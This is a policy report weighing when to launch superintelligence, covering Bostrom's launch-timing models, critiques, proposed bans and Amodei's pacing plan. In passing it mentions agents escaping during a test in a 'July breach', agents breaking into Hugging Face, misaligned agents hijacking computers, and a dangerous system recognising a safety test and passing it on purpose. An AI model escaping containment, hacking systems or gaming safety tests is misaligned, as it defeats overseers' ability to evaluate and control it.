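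Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by refusing to play. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation faces a small daily risk of death that adds up. The patient might wait if a better surgeon is likely to become available, though not for too long. Superintelligence is the operation, and the disease is ordinary ageing and illness, which will kill most people now alive within a few decades.

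Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also sets aside what he calls arcane questions, such as whether digital minds matter morally or whether people live in a simulation. He thinks those questions are important, but wants to see what follows from ordinary considerations first.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years, on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

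(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97 per cent.

At a risk of 96 per cent, for example, the average person could expect 56 years (0.04 × 1,400), which is more than 40.

The result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The result also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as the coming year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's model falls from 97 to 44 per cent, or to 72 per cent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

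Most people who want a slowdown, however, would like to launch later, when it is safer, or at least to keep that option.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's second model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. His formula for the best launch date gives these waits.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
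|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate, because rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress usually makes any wait pointless. Most of the waits in the table are under ten years, less than half of ControlAI's twenty.

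Unlike the 97 per cent figure, the table takes into account the option of launching later. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, then under the same model an immediate launch is best only when the risk is below about 19 per cent. A person who accepted all of Bostrom's assumptions and put the risk at 50 per cent should therefore want to wait more than nine years, even though launching today would be better than never launching.

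Bostrom then accounts for discounting and quality of life. Discounting favours a later launch because it shrinks the value of the centuries people might gain but hardly affects the years they might lose soon. Better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier one. His formulas give the following waits when the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% today | Risk of 50% today |
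|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discount of 3%, and later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years |

A better future would justify accepting more risk to launch at once, but only up to a limit. With this discount rate and speed of progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once if the risk were above 34 per cent, because a short wait would make people more likely to reach that future.

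Bostrom finds that risk aversion lengthens the waits somewhat but doesn't change the general pattern. Few people would bet their life on a coin toss that might double their remaining years, which suggests that they value the first decades of life more than later ones. Bostrom uses estimates of this preference from health economics.

### A simple rule for waiting

The short rule below is this report's own simplification of Bostrom's model, and it shows what drives these results. Let *m* be the chance that a person dies in a given year, *p* the risk that the launch kills everyone, and *L* the number of years people can expect to live after a successful launch. Suppose the launch is delayed by one year.

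- People who survive the year gain about one year of present life.
- A lower *p* adds *L* × (the fall in *p*) to everyone's life expectancy.
- A fraction *m* of people die before the launch and lose the (1 − *p*) × *L* years it would have given them on average.

Waiting therefore pays as long as *p* falls each year by more than

*m*(1 − *p*) − 1/*L*.

With *m* = 0.025, *p* = 0.2 and *L* = 1,400, a year's delay loses an average of 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years of life per person through deaths. Subtracting the year of present life that the delay provides leaves 27 years. Since 27 ÷ 1,400 is about 1.9 per cent, the risk has to fall by at least 1.9 percentage points, from 20 to about 18 per cent, for the delay to be worthwhile. Once safety research is too slow to reduce the risk by that much in a year, people should launch.

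Under this rule, the sequence's second step, building narrow tools, could make the third step safer even if researchers learned nothing about alignment from it. Medical tools could reduce the number of people who die during the delay, so researchers could spend longer working on the problem. If these tools halved the yearly death rate, the risk would have to fall by only 0.9 percentage points a year to justify waiting. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model would grow from eight months to 6.6 years.

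Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing, with or without AI, could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence. But he doubts that AI short of AGI will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around the time AGI becomes possible is more likely to be for the worse, through new bioweapons, drone swarms or a major war. The longer delay is therefore justified only if the narrow tools succeed, and nobody will know whether they will when the slowdown begins.

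Death rates also vary widely around the average. By the same rule, a sick person with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year should want to wait only if the risk falls by at least 7.9 percentage points, while a young adult with a 0.2 per cent chance needs a fall of only 0.09 points. The young adult's chance of dying will rise with age, so the second figure understates their reason to hurry. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner than one that weighs everyone's interests equally.

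The opposite would follow if a life were complete at about seventy, so that dying earlier was a misfortune but living longer added little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the old would have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people may want few extra years now only because old age is often painful and lonely. Even so, in a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over eighty would give up no more than a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

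### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale use.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress at different rates in the two phases. In Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and do not know how the final one will work. At the start of Phase 2, they can test the system itself, restrict it, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with their research. Bostrom calls the result a "safety windfall" and expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. He expects the easier problems to run out after that, with progress returning to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years and then becoming very slow.

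Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20 per cent and that a year of research in Phase 1 would lower it by one point. At that risk the waiting rule requires a reduction of 1.9 points, so the year of research is not worth the deaths that would occur during the delay. Once the system exists, the first year of testing halves the risk to 10 per cent, which is well worth the wait. Progress then slows to one point a year, but at a risk of 10 per cent the rule requires 2.2, so people should launch after a one-year pause.

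In Bostrom's calculations, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If the planner can also speed up Phase 1, doing so is often best because people reach the productive period sooner. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would arrive in five years by default, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

This advice conflicts with the sequence, which puts most of the delay into Phase 1. The advice rests on an assumption about how quickly safety research will progress once AGI exists, which nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers gives the assumption some support, but only for faults that people can already measure.

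A pause in Phase 2 also requires developers to keep a finished AGI secure, and Christiano doubts that they could. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes his view that if developers built very powerful AI and then delayed deployment for safety reasons, there is a good chance that somebody would steal it or that it would leak. The system might also escape during the tests that produce much of Bostrom's windfall, as agents did during a test in the July breach. A theft or an escape could end the pause before researchers had learned much from it.

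Competition is another difficulty. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he admits that it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is a few months.

A further version of the model adds safety tests. The planner starts by treating risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 per cent as equally likely, and each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is better than fixing a date in advance. Before the first test, the average risk is 50 per cent. A single pass lowers it to about 20 per cent, because the most dangerous systems would almost certainly have failed. That inference does not hold if a dangerous system can recognise the test and pass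 on purpose.

### Counting future people

Bostrom reached a very different result in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. On this count, safety matters far more than speed, because each year of delay in spreading through space would prevent a vast number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. If civilisation could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth one per cent of that time, or ten million years of delay, which makes a delay of a few decades negligible.

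On this view, an individual's death from old age does not count as a loss to humanity's future, so the waiting rule ignores it. The rule weighs the fall in AI risk only against the chance that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation during the delay. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year and the risk from AI is 20 per cent, waiting is worthwhile as long as the AI risk falls by more than 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08 percentage points, a year. That is less than a twentieth of the yearly fall the rule requires when only existing people count.

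*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) is a model of this kind. It assumes that the risk of other catastrophes is 0.1 per cent a year and that AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Binder also notes that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Because a person's yearly chance of dying is higher than humanity's, these actors accept more AI risk than is best for humanity. A company head or president who hopes to live long enough to benefit from a superintelligence has a personal reason to launch it too early.

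The table compares the two views, assuming that the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| What counts | Yearly fall in risk needed at the start | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| The lifespans of people now alive | 1.9 points | 8 months |
| The same, if tools halve the death rate | 0.9 points | 6.6 years |
| Long-run survival, other catastrophes at 1% a year | 0.8 points | 8 years |
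| Long-run survival, other catastrophes at 0.1% a year | 0.08 points | 29 years |

The last two rows differ only in a very uncertain empirical estimate. Bostrom expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow, and an aligned superintelligence might help contain it. So someone who cares a great deal about future people could still favour a fairly early launch if they thought the world was already in serious danger.

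### Objections to the calculation

Judging a launch by total years of life can justify terrible trades. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each. About 7.7 billion people would die, but the average lifespan would still rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would be worthwhile under the simple model. Bostrom could reply that each person's prospects improve, since nobody knows in advance who would survive. But many people would refuse such a lottery for themselves, and more would refuse to impose it on others.

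The surgery comparison obscures this problem because a patient can say no. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent central to his critique and complains that Bostrom never mentions it. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, but thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1 per cent. He considers it paternalistic to reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, and he rejects such paternalism when everyone's lives are at stake.

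He also objects that Bostrom's calculation is based on the length and quality of people's own lives, which leaves out the wish many of them have for humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, because an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may prefer an earlier one for the grandparent's sake. A wish that there should be people in the year 3000 has no opposing concern to cancel it out.

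Häggström suspects that the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has told other critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view behind this restriction as correct, but he thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, like a faction in a parliament. He points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now, and says his earlier papers on future generations were therefore even further from ordinary politics than this one.

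That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, because surgery on one patient does not put all future generations at risk. Bostrom offers the comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence without adding each time that it applies only if future people do not count.

The model also treats death as the worst outcome. An AI system, or a small group that controlled one, could keep people alive in miserable conditions. If one failed launch in ten left people to suffer for 1,400 years, and this were as bad as success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never comparison would fall from 97 to 88 per cent. But Bostrom also mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment.

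### A pause that never ends

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including poorly designed rules, a recession, secret projects and an overhang. One of the most serious is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but finds the water too cold. Each time the launch date arrives, they put it off a little longer. The delay could continue even if each decision were reasonable, because the people deciding will usually be neither very old nor very ill, and each new group will have its own reasons to wait.

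Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can affect whether it is worthwhile. Suppose a five-year pause would reduce the risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Using the numbers in Bostrom's simple model, existing people would get an average of 1,120 years of life if superintelligence were launched now and about 1,180 if it were launched after the pause. They would get only 40 if the pause never ended, so a 5 per cent chance of that would cancel the benefit. Someone who cared only about the long-run future, and thought it would be worth nothing without superintelligence, could accept a chance of about 15 per cent. Anyone who thinks humanity could flourish without superintelligence could accept a higher one.

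Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks a slowdown is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares people who worry that it will to a person on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will probably remember that they could build it. People who expect treaties to collapse, rivals to cheat and chips to get cheaper also have little reason to expect a slowdown to be permanent, since each of these would make it harder to maintain.

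But a treaty strong enough to last twenty years would have fewer of those weaknesses. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue anywhere else. He also worries more about a movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than about a technical measure by officials. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Senator Sanders is drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to twenty years for people who work on it. A law like that might be hard to repeal even after researchers had solved the problem. Aguirre's demand for provable safety guarantees could have a similar effect if no useful system can provide them.

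A company can pause on its own and plan from the start to resume if it doesn't persuade others to join. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends this kind of pause, during which the company would move its staff to alignment and products. Such a pause would almost certainly not be permanent, but it might be too short to develop a science of alignment.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want an open-ended worldwide ban, but not a permanent one. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They reject the choice between now and never because they think an AI built in a hurry would kill everyone and deliver none of the benefits. They agree with Bostrom about the value of success but think it is far less likely today than he does.

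### Would investment come back?

A pause might also become long because investors leave. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, LessWrong, 30 November 2026) argues that only steadily cheaper chips and growing investment drive AI progress. Investment has caused most of the recent acceleration, but it depends on momentum and market sentiment. Once it stopped, it would be hard to restart, so the essay concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest.

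This could slow progress considerably. If effective compute grew only because chips got cheaper, and the price of the same performance halved every two years, a tenfold increase would take almost seven years, instead of the one year that Genewein and colleagues estimate now. Better algorithms, which have been a large source of progress, would shorten that, but there would also be less money to pay the people who develop them.

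Markets reacted sharply in November to a crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which the essay cites. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that share prices fell so far that President Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated. The fall shows that investors are nervous, but not that they would stay away for years after a planned pause with a stated end.

Anthropic offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced eleven days later that the company would postpone pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. He said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security progress by then. Smaller research projects continued. A company can evidently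 announce a short delay soon after taking investors' money, but a six-week delay is little guide to whether it could pause for several years.

A pause that suddenly banned everything would frighten investors far more than one that limited new training on a published timetable. Under Hendrycks's proposal, companies could keep selling their existing systems, so they would still have revenue. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a slowdown would hurt American laboratories and the stock market, but the lost revenue might not go to Chinese companies.

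The worry that investment will collapse also conflicts with the worry about an overhang. A large stockpile of chips can build up during a pause only if companies keep buying them, and companies will stop buying if investors leave. Critics may fear either outcome, but they can't count the full harm of both against a pause.

An investment collapse could do both harm and good. The cures could come too late for people now alive. For someone who also gives weight to future generations, a slower approach to superintelligence may be an advantage, as long as safety research keeps its funding. That funding might also fall, because AI companies pay for much of the research, and they supply the models it studies.

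### Who gains power during the delay?

Bostrom worries that a long slowdown might require surveillance, and that an exemption for national security would move the most advanced work into the military. The work would then be more secret and less accountable, and the people doing it might be less competent at alignment. Military control could also make a coup easier. An international ban without exemptions would avoid some of these problems, but he fears that the system for enforcing it could drift towards a global dictatorship.

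Scher and colleagues argue that haste carries a similar danger. Bostrom's main calculations assume that everyone gets a long and healthy life if the launch succeeds, but whoever controlled the first superintelligence might not share its benefits. They might also face less opposition if the technology arrived before other countries or the public had time to prepare. Häggström worries about this when he imagines a company head who launches a superintelligence without asking anyone else. A delay could therefore either increase or reduce the concentration of power, depending on who enforces the pause, who would otherwise win the race, and how much either could do without the consent of others.

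### Evidence and values

Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements by showing how fast safety research lowers the risk, whether narrow tools reduce deaths, how investors respond to a pause, and how often governments lift emergency restrictions. The size of the risk is also a factual question, although estimates differ greatly. Noahpinion cites a large survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent, and the average estimate was 15 to 20 per cent. In Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50 per cent if developers go as fast as they can.

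No experiment can show whether possible future people count, how much a thousandth year of life is worth, or whether a majority may gamble with everyone's life. But these value judgements change the decision only when the risk falls at certain rates. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and Bostrom's death rates are right. If the risk falls by more than 1.9 percentage points a year, someone who counts only existing people and someone who cares about humanity's long-run survival should both wait rather than launch. If it falls by less than 0.08 points a year, neither should wait. Between those rates, only the second should wait.

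The sequence may well fall within that range. The tools that are easiest to keep narrow contribute little to alignment, so a strict version of the second step might lower the risk by only a fraction of a percentage point each year. That would justify the delay to people who care mainly about future generations. People who want to live long enough to benefit from superintelligence would need a stronger reason to accept it. Either the tools would have to save a great many lives, or the plan would have to allow more of the general systems and supervised agents that alignment research seems to need.

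## Would a different order work better?

A superintelligence would probably be an agent, yet the sequence holds back agents until near the end. Four other orders treat agents differently. One is to stop all frontier AI (the most capable general models), whether or not it acts by itself. Another is to slow all frontier progress but leave agents in use. A third is to stop nothing and try to change which kinds of AI arrive first. The fourth, Bostrom's, is to approach AGI fast and then pause briefly. These orders can be compared by how much people would learn about agents before superintelligence arrived, and what could go wrong while they learned.

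### Stopping everything

In 2022, Grace made a general case for slowing AI, an idea that many people who feared AI still dismissed as hopeless. She only tentatively favoured a slowdown, but she thought the usual reasons for ignoring the idea were poor. One was that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, and she offered penicillin as a counterexample. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If small obstacles can delay such a valuable drug for a decade, deliberate opposition can probably delay AI.

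Grace also doubts that AI development is an arms race. In her simplest arms-race model, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes all 10 of its rival's units. Each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that both countries lose everything if either builds. The average results for one country are now as follows:

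| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 | −6 |
| Do not build | 0 | −10 |

Each country now does best by copying the other, so both could stop without either having a reason to cheat. With the same payoffs, copying is best whenever the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 per cent. A country should always build below that range and never build above it. The thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but the middle range fits what some AI executives say. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too. Amodei said something similar in February.

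Grace points out that regulators don't need much expertise to slow a whole field, because even badly aimed rules usually slow things down. Slowing agents first requires much more precise rules, since they have to restrain agents but not tools. Under a complete stop, inspectors would not have to tell an agent from a chatbot, a distinction the draft treaty's methods can't make, and companies could not keep training stronger agents in private.

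### What two bills would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Five days later, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, in the British Parliament. The two bills define superintelligence very differently.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

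The first definition is close to the usual meaning of AGI but does not mention agency, so it would cover a general system that only answered questions, such as a successful Scientist AI. It might also cover today's leading chatbots, depending on whether "human" means an average person or an expert. It would not cover AlphaFold, because AlphaFold is narrow.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines superintelligence to include any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Such a system need not be general or more intelligent than people. The draft also restricts four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological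 weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human direction.

That word comes close to separating agents from tools. Under the draft, a system still acts independently if people merely supply resources or carry out its instructions, so a company couldn't make an agent count as a tool by hiring someone to press the buttons. This partly answers Yudkowsky's old objection to planning tools, that users might follow plans they did not understand.

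The draft also makes it a crime to automate AI research if the AI system influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. *A Narrow Path* left unclear whether ControlAI's rule against AI that improves AI would cover ordinary coding assistants. The draft would let an engineer use one to carry out a design that a person had approved. But Chen and colleagues' automated alignment researchers would probably be illegal, because the agents chose their own methods. A person could approve each method first, but this would be a lot of work, since the agents made 1,601 attempts. Good intentions would be no defence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

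The table gives a plain reading of how the two proposals would treat several systems.

| System | Sanders–Casar summary | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Allowed | Allowed |
| General question-answerer at expert level | Banned | Probably allowed if people direct its use |
| Coding agent like the one that translated Bun | Banned if its model matches people broadly | Allowed, but training it is risky if that also improves its hacking |
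| Agents that do alignment research unsupervised | Banned if their model matches people broadly | Banned |
| Narrow agent that hacks by itself | Banned if it could undermine the government | Developing it is a crime |

The American proposal would therefore remove most of the general tools that might help with alignment, and the British one would remove the agents. Both would leave AlphaFold available, though it helps least with alignment.

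Neither proposal plans for the sequence's third step. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. That condition is fairly easy to meet, since it requires a working regulator and not a solution to alignment. But if the ban covered every model as capable as a person, there might be little advanced development left to resume. ControlAI's draft, which would require the British government to seek a worldwide ban, has no end date either.

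Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Sanders and Casar had not released the full text of theirs when they announced it, and its support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Pinsent Masons expects the US bill to make little progress with a Republican Congress and a president who wants faster development, and notes that British bills from individual MPs very rarely pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not back Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel hopes to make the government confront the issue before the UK chairs the G20 in 2027.

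Others have proposed simpler measures. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. This would not require defining superintelligence, but it would also limit the computing available for narrow tools. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

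People would learn little about stronger agents during a complete stop, because nobody would be building any. Researchers could keep studying existing agents, if the law let them, and no new generation of agents would put anyone at risk. This suits people who never want a superintelligence. For those who do want one, a stop has the same weakness as a strict version of the sequence, because it ends with a large jump made by people whose experience is out of date. It also gives up general tools.

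### Slowing everything while agents stay in use

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the signatories included the chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

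The signatories wanted a way to slow down because no company could risk doing so alone, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* interprets the request as preparation for a future slowdown, with no change of pace yet.

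In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what could go wrong. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

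He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises.

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law or other rules get in the way.
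3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei does not want to slow agents in particular. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and thinks even one or two extra years spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger. This is the best argument for pacing rather than the sequence. People would keep working with gradually stronger agents, as Christiano recommends, but would have longer to study each one. If new models arrived once a year instead of every six months, two more generations would appear instead of four in the two years it might take to understand a serious fault.

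The danger is that people would learn from real accidents, because agents would stay in use inside and outside companies, and any of them might do something worse than the July breach. Pacing also does little if it affects only what customers can buy. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then have stronger agents than anyone else, and the public would learn less about those agents.

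### Who would judge the companies?

Critics also object that under Amodei's plan companies would judge themselves. An embedded evaluator can check whether a company follows its own rules, which is especially useful before a model's release, when the July and September incidents happened. But a company can follow rules that are too weak, and an evaluator who can only report cannot stop anything. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none of them did much to keep the promise. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge.

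Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a related criticism. Anthropic says it sets an example that other companies copy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes works, but he thinks Anthropic's own standard is far too low and that the company encourages others to race to superintelligence by doing so itself. He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. This disagreement matters for pacing because a few more years of careful engineering may be enough if such work can make a superintelligence safe, but may not produce a scientific breakthrough if alignment needs one.

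Amodei can reply that he does not want companies to make the final decisions. The Decoder reports that in a June essay he called for compulsory tests by outside experts and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. Amadori, who works at ControlAI, answered that governments must restrict development and not just deployment. The July breach supports Amadori's view, since a test before release would have come too late. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

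Companies have done more than governments to carry out the plan, but they have mainly done the easiest part. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too. Both companies have also delayed some of their own work. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. No limit on the rate of progress had been agreed by November, when Pachocki proposed one based on log-perplexity.

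Governments have been less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The criticism is partly fair, because Amodei also wants tighter controls on advanced chips so that China cannot overtake democratic countries during the slowdown. It will be hard to persuade China to join an agreement that he wants the United States to negotiate from a position of strength.

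The US government has nevertheless shown that it can delay AI products. Before the July letter, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks because of export controls, and officials made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages, according to Fortune (2026). These delays gave defenders some time but did not stop either company from training its next model. Under Plan A, governments would go much further by setting the pace of research and inspecting each other's data centres.

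### Changing what comes first

A third approach is to influence the order in which technologies arrive without stopping any of them. Bostrom called this differential technological development. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle that governments and funders should delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward those that reduce it. They describe three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as better monitoring might do for agents. Defensive technologies protect people from it, as secure software would. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, as AlphaFold does for some scientific work.

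The time between a danger appearing and a defence being ready matters most. Suppose agents will be able to break into most computer systems in two years, and engineers need four years to secure those systems. The world would then be exposed for two years. Governments could close the gap by delaying the agents for two years, by securing the systems two years sooner, or by delaying the agents for one year and securing the systems one year sooner. The second option needs no slowdown and the third needs only one year, so both are easier to start without a treaty.

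*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this thinking to the order in which AI might change the world. It describes three possible paths.

| Path | What happens first | What people know about agents before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI research speeds itself up while little else changes | Very little |
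| Turbocharged economy | Agents take over more and more work across the economy | A lot, through trial and error |
| Epistemics first | AI improves how people find information, make decisions and cooperate | Some, as stronger agents gradually join systems people already rely on |

Forethought argues that the order matters because early changes affect who has power, what people believe about AI and what tools they have when the next change comes. The best preparation therefore depends on the order. In a silent intelligence explosion, superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's, so people should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to slow down together. If AI first transforms the economy, voters will care far more about it, so plans that need strong political support become more realistic, but governments may struggle to keep up with private companies. If better collective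 reasoning comes first, large-scale agreements that look hopeless now might become possible.

Forethought also thinks people can influence the order. Funders can invest in some technologies before others, and governments and companies can speed up or slow adoption. Forethought considers a silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous, so it favours speeding up useful kinds of AI that contribute little to superintelligence. People today are also well placed to shape the earliest changes, because they can predict these better than later ones and nobody else can work on them in time. Later problems will get more attention and perhaps a great deal of automated research.

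One could reply that AGI will arrive before any of these other changes. Forethought answers that technology rarely advances in sudden leaps, and that current systems already seem close to what many of the changes require. But Forethought is more sure that the order matters than it is of which order is best.

The sequence could backfire if governments stop companies from releasing agents but not from using them internally. The public would get narrow tools and see little change, while agents sped up AI research inside the companies. The first step would then have helped cause the silent intelligence explosion. A slowdown of agents has to cover companies' use of agents in their own research, or it may leave the world less prepared than no slowdown would.

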